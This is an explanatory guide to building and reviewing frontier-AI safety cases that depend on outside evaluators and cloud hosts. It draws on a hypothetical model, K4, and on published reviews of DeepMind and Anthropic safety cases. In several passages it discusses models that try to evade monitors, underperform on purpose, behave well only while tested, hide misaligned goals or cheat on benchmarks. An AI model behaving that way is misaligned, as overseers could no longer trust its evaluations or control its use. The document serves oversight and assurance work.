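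*Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a safety case with a built-in end point. The case allows a margin for improvements in the model's abilities, such as those from a year of better tools and prompting, and requires a new safety case once the improvements exceed that margin. The sketch lists a report by external red-teamers among its evidence without describing it further, which is fine in a sketch but wouldn't be enough in a real case.

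### Drawing dependencies in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, now publishes the rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle called a goal contains a claim, and a circle called a solution points to evidence. Arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it.

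An oval marked "A" contains an assumption, which SCSC defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the claim it is attached to. "No Brackwater executive orders a copy of K4" belongs in an oval because Kestrin has no evidence about what Brackwater's executives might order. "Brackwater keeps the network closed" should not be recorded as an assumption, because Kestrin can get evidence for it. Kestrin should use an assumption only after it has searched for evidence and found none, and should state what would follow if the assumption were false.

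An away goal repeats, word for word, a claim that somebody supports in a different module. (A module is a self-contained piece of argument, often with its own author.) If Brackwater writes an argument about its network, Kestrin can cite Brackwater's conclusion as an away goal. Kestrin can't add support of its own underneath, because the support has to be in Brackwater's module. Part of Kestrin's argument might look like this in text:

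- **Goal:** K4 cannot reach the internet while Kestrin's engineers use it.
  - **Goal:** K4's own machines refuse outgoing connections. **Solution:** results of Kestrin's configuration tests.
  - **Away goal, from Brackwater's network module:** No route leads from the cluster to the internet.
  - **Goal:** Kestrin stops K4 within five minutes if a route opens. **Solution:** records of Kestrin's shutdown drills.
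  - **Assumption:** Nobody at Brackwater opens a route on purpose and hides it from Kestrin's probes.

Brackwater may not want to reveal how its network works. SCSC lets a module's owner publish only an interface, which lists the claims the module offers, the conditions attached to them, and any support it needs from elsewhere. A reviewer could then confirm that Kestrin had copied Brackwater's claim correctly, but couldn't judge whether the claim was true. Someone the reviewer trusts would have to read the full module to judge that.

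A contract module records how a claim in one module supports a claim in another. The name is unfortunate, because a GSN contract has no legal force and nobody can sue over it. Kestrin needs it in addition to a signed agreement. Whoever writes one should make four checks:

1. Match the claims. Brackwater's claim about the cluster has to support the claim Kestrin needs, at least in part.
2. Compare the conditions on both sides, including any that a claim inherits from elsewhere in its module.
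3. Confirm that every claim or piece of evidence cited from another module actually exists there.
4. Decide whether the supporting claims are strong enough together, and find more support if they aren't.

The second check probably catches the most interesting mistakes. In SCSC's example, a claim has to hold seven days a week but the supporting argument covers only Monday to Friday, so the contract is invalid however good the weekday evidence is. A gap like this would matter for K4, because Kestrin's engineers may well use it on a Sunday, when nobody at Brackwater is watching the network.

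Conditions are harder to spot when they are deep inside a module. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues) describes how a group of aerospace companies tried modular safety cases on an aircraft system. In one illustration, a module offers a general claim that the computer keeps its software partitions separate, but a note lower down limits the evidence to two partitions, p and q. Anyone who copied only the top claim would overstate what the module supports. Brackwater could similarly claim to isolate all its customers' clusters after testing only one of its halls.

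The companies first recorded their contracts in tables, but the tables were hard to use. They had no room for the reasoning that connected one claim to another, and readers of the diagram couldn't see the links. Fenn and colleagues therefore proposed drawing the contract in GSN as a separate module. A separate module also makes suppliers easier to replace, because if Kestrin moved K4 to another provider, it could rewrite the contract module without changing its main argument.

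SCSC still accepts a table, but recommends a diagram when the claims don't match exactly and somebody has to argue that the support is adequate. Kestrin has only two outside parties, so a table with a sentence of reasoning for each match would probably be enough. The diagram notation makes an argument easier to inspect, but doesn't show whether its claims are true.

### The dependency register

A diagram is a poor place to keep dates and contract terms. Kestrin should put these in a dependency register, a table in the safety case with one row for each dependency:

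| Claim | Party | Kind | Undertaking | Who can enforce it | Independent check | Expiry | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test of checkpoint 212 was sound | Aldermoor | Finished finding | None | Nobody | Kestrin reruns 200 of the 2,000 tasks | 30 September, or any change to K4, its tools or its monitors | Rely on Kestrin's own tests, or stop K4 |
| Aldermoor reports any serious fault in the test | Aldermoor | Notice of trouble | Report within three days | Kestrin | Kestrin rechecks the scoring code monthly | When Kestrin stops citing the finding | Drop the finding |
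| No route leads from the cluster to the internet | Brackwater | Continuing work | Two engineers approve every network change | Kestrin | Probes every five minutes | End of contract | Stop K4 |
| Brackwater reports any open route or intrusion | Brackwater | Notice of trouble | Report within two hours | Kestrin | Compare notices with probe results | End of contract | Stop K4 and inspect the network |
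| No intruder reaches the servers | Brackwater | Continuing work | Locked cages and escorted visitors | Kestrin | Outside inspection every quarter | 90 days after the last inspection | Withdraw the keys to K4's weights |
| Brackwater's staff do not copy K4 | Brackwater | Restraint | No copying, and access for named staff only | Kestrin | Hardware attestation and access records | When Brackwater proves it has deleted the weights | Withdraw the keys; none for a readable copy already made |
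| Nobody alters the logs | Brackwater | Restraint | Write-once storage | Kestrin | Digital fingerprints stored elsewhere | One year after the contract ends | Use Kestrin's second copy |
| The monitors run whenever K4 runs | Brackwater | Continuing work | Never switch off the monitors while K4 is running | Kestrin | A signal every minute | End of contract | K4 stops by itself |

Only Kestrin can enforce these undertakings, so a reviewer should ask who at Kestrin would decide whether to overlook a breach, and whether whoever decides also wants K4 to keep running.

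Aldermoor's finding expires if Kestrin changes anything around K4, such as a tool or a filter, even if the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift.

Each fallback has to work without help from the party that failed. "Ask Brackwater to close the route" would be a bad fallback, because Brackwater may be the reason the route is still open. The row on copying has no complete fallback, because withdrawing the keys can't retrieve weights that somebody has already decrypted. Kestrin should leave this gap visible so that the reviewer can see which promise matters most.

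The register also makes it easier to write the main text honestly. Here is a misleading way to cite the two companies:

> Independent experts have verified that K4 is safe, and our cloud provider guarantees its isolation.

Here is an accurate one:

> Between 1 and 26 March, Aldermoor tested whether checkpoint 212 of K4 evades its monitors. Aldermoor relied on monitoring records that Kestrin supplied and did not examine the network. Brackwater has promised Kestrin by contract to keep the cluster offline and to report any open route within two hours. Kestrin's own probes have found no open route since 1 April.

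The misleading version draws a conclusion about the whole system from one test and presents Brackwater's promise as a fact about the network. The accurate version reports the promise and the probe results separately, so a reviewer who gives the promise little weight can still evaluate the probe results. It also discloses that Aldermoor relied on Kestrin's records.

### What an audit's conclusion takes on trust

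Every evaluator takes some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues defined their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) partly so that readers could see what those things are. The costs in this table are loose estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | What the auditors do | What readers still have to trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks, with some internal documents | The company's own statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
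| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months repeating a sample of the company's tests, reading records and interviewing staff | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
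| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Nobody has an entirely new way to evade checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

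The assurance level describes how confident auditors are in their conclusion, whether or not it is favorable, so a company could get a high-assurance report that its safeguards are terrible. The level also applies only to that particular conclusion. If auditors examined Kestrin's release process at AAL-2, Kestrin couldn't attach "AAL-2" to a claim about Brackwater's network, which those auditors never examined.

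Aldermoor isn't strictly an auditor, because it didn't judge K4 against a fixed standard, but its few weeks of testing are closest to AAL-1. Kestrin should therefore copy the matching entry from the third column into its safety case as a separate claim: "The monitoring records and model that Kestrin gave Aldermoor were complete and correct." Kestrin has to support this claim about itself with evidence such as access logs. Without that evidence, a reader who distrusts Kestrin gains little from Aldermoor's report.

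At AAL-2, auditors also check that the model they tested is the one in use. They can do this by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers. Kestrin could buy that check for K4 without paying for a full AAL-2 audit.

### Adding up the doubts

The register shows where the argument could fail, but not whether the combined risk of failure is too high. Suppose Kestrin wants to use K4 for a full year and has argued that its top-level claim holds if four premises hold throughout. Its staff assign each premise a doubt, which is their estimate of the probability that it is false. Before they made these estimates, the board set a limit of 0.10 on the sum of the doubts. The figures are invented.

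| Premise | No notice duty | With a notice duty | With a version check and hardware attestation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor's finding is right | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The K4 in use matches the version Aldermoor tested | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Brackwater keeps K4 isolated | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Kestrin hears of any trouble in time to act | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Total doubt, at most** | **0.19** | **0.12** | **0.085** |

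The chance that at least one premise fails can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing:

0.04 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.19

This holds even if the failures are connected. An engineer who leaves a route open may also be the person who should have reported it, in which case isolation and notice fail together. The sum counts that event twice, so it may be too high, but it is never too low. If Kestrin instead multiplied the four chances of success, the doubt would fall by only 0.01, to about 0.18, which doesn't justify the doubtful assumption that the failures are independent.

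In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this "sum of doubts" method to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They list independence among its assumptions, although the upper limit on doubt holds without it. To be 95% confident in a conclusion that rested on seven parts, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, because a total doubt of 0.05 split evenly across seven parts leaves about 0.007 for each.

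A notice duty cuts Kestrin's total from 0.19 to 0.12, more than the other two measures combined. However, it does not reduce the 0.04 for the first premise, because a promise to report faults does not fix any bug that Aldermoor's scoring code had on 26 March. The promise only makes it less likely that Aldermoor finds a bug and does not tell Kestrin. To reduce the 0.04, Kestrin would have to rerun more of the test or pay a second evaluator to repeat it.

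Kestrin also needs the two technical measures. The version check uses the fingerprint of the weights in Aldermoor's report. Hardware attestation reduces the risk of copying by Brackwater's staff, which Kestrin considers the most likely way for isolation to fail. The remaining 0.01 is mostly the risk of an open network route. If Kestrin skipped either measure, the total would no longer be below the limit. It would be exactly 0.10 without the version check and 0.105 without attestation.

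Even 0.085 doesn't account for a possible gap in the argument itself. Perhaps K4 could do harm on the internal network without evading any monitor that Aldermoor tested. Barrett and colleagues assign a separate doubt to each step of the reasoning for this reason. If Kestrin did the same and put the chance that its four premises weren't enough at 0.02, the total would be 0.105, and the case would exceed the limit.

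A doubt of 0.085 means that the argument has up to an 8.5% chance of being wrong. It isn't the chance that K4 causes a disaster, since a premise can fail for a year without anyone getting hurt. Whether that doubt is tolerable depends on what could happen if the argument is wrong. A limit of 0.10 might suit a coding model that could at worst damage Kestrin's own files, but it looks much too high for one that could help cause mass deaths.

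### How long K4 could run exposed

The doubt about notice is the hardest to estimate, because "in time to act" is vague. Kestrin can make it more concrete by estimating how many days K4 would run while one of its safeguards was broken and nobody at Kestrin knew:

expected exposed days a year = incidents a year × (days to detect + days to notify)

Suppose the outside parties have 0.2 serious incidents a year between them and take 20 days to detect one. Without a duty tailored to K4, they might then take 70 days to tell Kestrin, about as long as American nuclear suppliers can take to report a defect. With Aldermoor's three-day deadline applied to every incident, the wait would be much shorter:

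- 0.2 × (20 + 70) = 18 days
- 0.2 × (20 + 3) = 4.6 days

These are averages over many years, and most years would have no incident. In a year with one, K4 would run exposed for 90 days under the slow arrangement or 23 under the fast one. The calculation assumes that Kestrin stops K4 as soon as it hears of the problem and doesn't discover it first.

Once the three-day duty is in place, detection accounts for 4 of the remaining 4.6 days. Negotiating the deadline down to two hours would save only about half a day a year, whereas halving the detection time would save two days. Kestrin should therefore next ask Aldermoor and Brackwater to look for faults more often, since a duty to report what they know gives them no reason to find out more and might even give them a reason to look less.

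### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Many safety engineers would distrust these calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods, and most often used peer review, checklists and a deliberate search for reasons to doubt the argument. The paper also describes attempts by Graydon and Holloway to reproduce published examples of numerical methods, which mostly failed or gave implausible results.

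The choice of arithmetic can matter too. In one example from the 2025 paper on confidence, where the doubts were fairly large, adding the doubts gave a lower limit of zero for confidence in a claim, while multiplying gave a confidence of 0.2. A decision-maker who saw only one of these figures could easily misjudge how much support the claim had.

The objection holds against anyone who treats 0.085 as accurate to three decimal places. Nobody has a long record of how often evaluators are wrong about whether a model evades its monitors, so Kestrin's 0.04 is someone's judgement. A total just below the limit is also suspicious. Kestrin should have people write down their estimates and reasons before anyone adds up the figures, and should keep the original figures if it later revises them.

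Kestrin can use ranges to show how much depends on these judgements. After all three improvements, its staff might agree on the following:

| Premise | Low doubt | High doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor's finding is right | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The versions match | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Brackwater keeps K4 isolated | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Kestrin hears of trouble in time | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| **Total** | **0.037** | **0.18** |

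The limit of 0.10 falls well inside this range, so Kestrin can't claim to have met it. The ranges still help it decide what to do next. At the high end, the doubt about Aldermoor's finding alone is 0.08, so even if Brackwater behaved perfectly, there would be almost no room for error anywhere else. A second test of K4 would therefore probably help more than another month of negotiating with Brackwater.

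Kestrin could also make its argument without numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets three requirements for confidence in an argument. Each step must be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The evidence for each premise must pass a threshold of credibility. Whoever makes the argument must also search thoroughly for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence, and record how they dealt with each one. Kestrin would have to show that its four premises are enough to establish its conclusion, explain why it finds Aldermoor's report credible, and list the doubts it considered.

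Some engineers summarise such a list as a count, for example "nine of eleven defeaters resolved". This shows that work is unfinished, but the two unresolved defeaters could be trivial or fatal, so a reviewer has to read them.

In a purely qualitative argument, every premise can pass its threshold while the small doubts that remain add up to a large one without anyone noticing. Adding rough figures is an easy way to catch this. Making the estimates can also be useful even if the results aren't. Two of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried a formal method of weighing its evidence. According to Barrett and colleagues, the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful".

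Kestrin should therefore make its case in words and use the sum to check whether it has accepted too many small doubts. If the sum stays below the limit only when every estimate is at the favourable end of its range, Kestrin should start with fewer engineers and a shorter period, and wait for the second test before adding engineers or time.

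## Challenging the reliance and acting when it fails

Kestrin filled in its own dependency register and wants K4 in use, so someone who neither wrote the safety case nor negotiated the contracts should check every row before the board approves it. The reviewer should start by trying to show that K4 isn't safe. Barrett and colleagues took this approach to Google DeepMind's safety case, because people who write a case tend to notice the evidence that supports it.

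### Checking an undertaking

For each row that relies on a promise, the reviewer should take six steps:

1. Get the signed document, with its schedules and amendments. Kestrin's summary won't do, since its first draft contained a promise that Brackwater never made.
2. Compare the document's scope and dates with the claim, word by word.
3. Ask who can enforce the promise, and which person there would decide whether to.
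4. Look for caps and exits, such as low limits on liability, rights to suspend the service, exceptions for maintenance, and clauses that let the party change its terms by giving notice.
5. Write to the outside party, quote the sentence that cites it, and ask whether it accepts the citation.
6. Record each doubt as a defeater, and either answer it or mark it as open.

The reviewer should send the fifth letter directly, because Kestrin might phrase the question to get a yes. At Brackwater, it should go to the engineers who run the network as well as the lawyers, because the lawyers may not know what happens during maintenance.

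Suppose the reviewer does all this in late March and finds four problems:

| Doubt | Kestrin's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Brackwater's contract ends on 31 August, but the claim runs to 30 September | Brackwater signs an extension | Answered |
| The promise about network changes exempts "emergency maintenance", which Brackwater alone defines | Kestrin's probes would find a route and stop K4 within five minutes | Open, because K4 could still use the route for five minutes |
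| The landlord hasn't signed the duties that Brackwater agreed to pass on | None yet | Open, and Kestrin withholds the keys to K4's weights until the landlord signs |
| Aldermoor approved the words "2,000 coding tasks", but the draft says "2,000 realistic coding tasks" | Kestrin deletes "realistic" | Answered |

An open defeater doesn't necessarily invalidate the safety case. The board might decide that five minutes of exposure is tolerable, but it should record who accepted the risk and why. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own safety case and wrote that the case would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues objected that the company neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

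### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have this combination.

The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0. Each first read the safety case alone and noted concerns, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. They then worked together to check the logic, sketch the system and its surroundings, and work out several ways the model could cause severe harm. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against the safety case.

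The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the first part, which DeepMind had supported with the premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only that someone could change a critical system and that the usual checks failed.

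The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Neither the Knight Capital nor the CrowdStrike accident shows that a saboteur could easily go unnoticed. But DeepMind's premise was that humans *cannot* cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, and the CrowdStrike accident alone refutes that.

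The reviewers also thought DeepMind had concluded too much from its tests. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on their draft near the end. They saw no hazard analysis and no detailed account of who would oversee the model. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it purely as research. Some of their objections may therefore have good answers in documents DeepMind never published.

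They recommend that a developer who has to withhold evidence still disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Kestrin could do this with Brackwater's contract. If it leaves the contract out without saying so, a reviewer can't tell whether Brackwater made a confidential promise or no promise at all.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

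METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft of its own internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR rated each main claim on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether it agreed.

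METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. METR also questioned a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had first answered that this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

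METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't use that kind of evidence.

Anthropic listed the claims that would have to stay true for its assessment to cover similar future models. One of METR's objections was that the list left out a claim about the conduct of Anthropic's customers, namely that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards. A reviewer who checks only the rows in Kestrin's register would miss this kind of dependency, so the reviewer should also search the argument for outside parties that have no row.

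Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft. In its review of the new version, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, and now fully agreed that Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals. METR remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals.

METR worked from documents, Anthropic's answers, outside research and its own tests of Claude models. It doesn't mention having access to Anthropic's training code or monitoring systems, and it recommended that someone red-team the monitoring. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that the monitoring works.

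Readers of METR's review can't see everything METR saw. METR withdrew or softened several objections after private replies from Anthropic. It also learned privately that one of Anthropic's sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments. It judged the five redactions in the public report broadly reasonable, but didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR privately.

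Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but METR only had to reword one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training. METR was also free to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been conspicuous. Kestrin should give its own reviewer at least that freedom. METR wants future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

### Compliance reviews

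A third-party compliance review tests whether Kestrin does what its argument describes, which a reviewer may not know even after finding no fault in the argument. The compliance reviewer takes the commitments in the safety case or the developer's safety framework and asks for proof that staff carried them out.

For K4, the reviewer might check whether the network probes ran every five minutes. That schedule would produce nearly 53,000 probes between April and September, and a short program could find any gaps. The reviewer could then compare Brackwater's list of network changes with the approvals from two engineers, and ask to watch a shutdown drill on a day that Kestrin didn't choose.

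Barrett and colleagues give a reason for such reviews in one of their counter-cases, where they argue that tests of a model can't justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the developer's processes and organisation. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to commissioning a review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are largely of this kind.

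As with the Illinois audits, Kestrin could pass a compliance review with weak safeguards. If it had promised to probe the network only once a month, K4 could be exposed for weeks without Kestrin breaking any commitment. The board needs a review of the argument first, and then a compliance review while K4 is in use.

### Who can raise a challenge, and what stops them

Employees are usually the first to know that a developer has misdescribed an outside party's work, and they risk the most by speaking up. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

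The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say their contact with evaluators counted against them. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Tomek Korbak says the company told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. Jasmine Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get it removed.

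OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It says an investigation found that all three fired employees had broken clear policies on sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also claims they did so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

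Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it announced an agreement with METR the following month. But an agreement doesn't make employees willing to talk, so anyone reviewing a safety case after such a dispute should ask the evaluator whether its contacts at the developer changed during the work and whether people became more guarded.

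Whistleblower law gives employees only partial protection. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with power to act. It doesn't clearly protect an employee who tells a private evaluator the same thing. An engineer at Kestrin who learns that Aldermoor tested the wrong checkpoint would be safer telling the attorney general than telling Aldermoor, but only if the error counted as a serious danger.

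Evaluators know when a developer has overstated their findings, but a confidentiality agreement may stop them from correcting the claim in public, and they may want the developer's business next year. Business customers can demand to see a safety case before they buy, and can decline to buy if the developer's answers are poor. However, they rarely know enough to ask about a carve-out or an old checkpoint, and Kestrin has no customers for K4.

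Regulators can demand documents nobody else can get, but often only after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and seeks court orders, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

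The suit shows how much a regulator may depend on the company it is investigating. Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports to his office. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office had served a subpoena but says OpenAI still hasn't answered "detailed questions" about the incidents. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively and that the state is singling it out over a problem every major lab has identified. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman also points to the independent reports the company has published on the incident.

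OpenAI can cite those reports as proof of openness, and the state can cite their findings. Any evaluator that writes an incident report should expect lawyers to quote it, which is another reason for the report to state exactly what the evaluator examined. A court could eventually order both sides to produce their evidence, but Kestrin's six months with K4 would probably be over before a case like this reached trial.

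### When an evaluator gives no assessment

Anthropic's account of Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example of how to report that an evaluator reached no finding. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the engagement "did not yield conclusive results" and includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed.

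Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time. Apollo therefore "declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6", as it writes in *A Science of Scheming* on its website. According to the summary, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

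Anthropic's phrase alone could suggest that Apollo had finished its tests and got mixed results. The joint summary corrects that impression. Writing only that Apollo "did not find any instances of egregious misalignment" would have been accurate but would have misled almost all readers.

The System Card treats a second outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, differently because it did reach findings. The institute spent three working days testing an early snapshot and saw no attempts to sabotage safety research. It later confirmed that its conclusions seemed representative of the final model. It also warned that Opus 4.6 might behave differently outside a test, since the model could tell which of two conversations was an evaluation 80% of the time. Anthropic could cite these findings as evidence, with the institute's caveats.

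Five days after the release, Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report listed "external testing" among its grounds for finding no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, but didn't name the testers. The institute's work supports that finding and Apollo's doesn't, but a reader who hadn't seen the System Card might assume that both do. A developer should name each evaluator whose findings it relies on.

If Aldermoor declined to assess a later checkpoint of K4, Kestrin could write:

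> Aldermoor had access to checkpoint 230 from 2 to 6 June. It gave no assessment, because K4 often remarked that it was in a test. Aldermoor's work is not evidence for or against K4's safety.

Kestrin should send Aldermoor this wording for approval, as it would for a finding. It should also list every evaluator it hired, including any that reached no conclusion. Otherwise it could hire five and cite only the one that judged K4 favorably.

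### What to do when a party fails

Suppose Aldermoor writes to Kestrin on 9 June. Its scoring code ignored any task that ran out of time, and those tasks contained 11 more attempts to evade the monitors. The total is therefore 14 attempts in 2,000 tasks, not three, and the rate is 0.7% instead of 0.15%. Kestrin's safety case defines "rarely" as less than 0.5%. Kestrin should now do the following:

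1. **Suspend the claim.** Kestrin marks "K4 rarely tries to evade its monitors" as unsupported on the day the letter arrives. It can argue with Aldermoor afterwards.
2. **Find every argument that used it.** Kestrin searches the register and the argument for the finding, and also checks safety cases for other models.
3. **Apply the fallback or restrict use.** Kestrin stops K4 if the safety case fails without the claim. If it doesn't, fewer engineers or fewer permissions may be enough.
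4. **Notify.** Kestrin tells everyone who received the safety case, its own engineers, and any regulator to which it owes a report.
5. **Reassess.** Kestrin gets new evidence, rewrites the claim if necessary, and has the reviewer check the result before K4 returns to full use.

The second step usually turns up something unexpected. If 400 engineers each give K4 ten tasks a day and the test rate carries over to ordinary work, Kestrin would have expected 6 attempts a day and should now expect 28. It may have hired only enough people to read the alerts from 6. The safety case for K4's successor may also argue that the new model resembles K4 and is therefore unlikely to evade monitors, so an error about K4 can weaken the safety cases of several later models. Anthropic similarly argued from Opus 4.6's resemblance to Opus 4.5, and METR doubted that the two were similar enough to support the argument.

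The third step is to check whether the fallback works. Kestrin's register lists its own tests as the fallback for Aldermoor's finding, and Kestrin reran 200 of the 2,000 tasks. But it used Aldermoor's scoring code, so the rerun had the same bug. The sample is also too small. Even if K4 made no attempts in 200 correctly scored tasks, Kestrin could only rule out rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Kestrin therefore has to stop K4, or perhaps make a new argument, one that doesn't need the claim, for letting 20 engineers continue while somebody reads every transcript.

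Kestrin could model the notice on the System Card's changelog. When better checks showed that Opus 4.6 had cheated on more benchmark questions than Anthropic first thought, Anthropic published the date, the old score, the new score and the reason. It also disclosed that it had rechecked only the best-scoring version of one test. The corrections were tiny (one score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%), but readers can see exactly what changed. Kestrin should also record which claims it suspended.

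Other failures need a different first response:

| What happens | What Kestrin does first | What it needs before relying on the party again |
|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor withdraws its finding | Removes the citation at once, even if it disputes the reasons | A new test, by Aldermoor or someone else |
| A court order or contract bars Brackwater from answering questions | Treats the silence as a possible incident, and stops K4 if it can't check the network and access records itself | Its own evidence about the cluster, or an answer from Brackwater |
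| Brackwater announces a move to another server hall | Ends the physical security claim on the date of the move | An inspection of the new hall before K4 runs there |

A failure to report a problem is the hardest of these to notice. Kestrin could ask Brackwater to confirm every Monday that it knows of no open route, intrusion or missing disk, and suspend the claims if a confirmation doesn't arrive. This works well if Brackwater forgets to report a problem, but is less certain to work if a secret court order forbids the report, because American courts haven't settled whether a court can force a company to keep giving such confirmations.

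If every small correction stops K4 and sends 400 engineers home, Aldermoor's staff may start to doubt that a bug is worth reporting, and Kestrin's managers may press them to call it minor. Kestrin should therefore agree in advance which faults stop K4 and which only restrict it. The head of engineering, who needs K4 to meet deadlines, shouldn't decide when it restarts. Kestrin could give that decision to the board member who receives Aldermoor's full reports.
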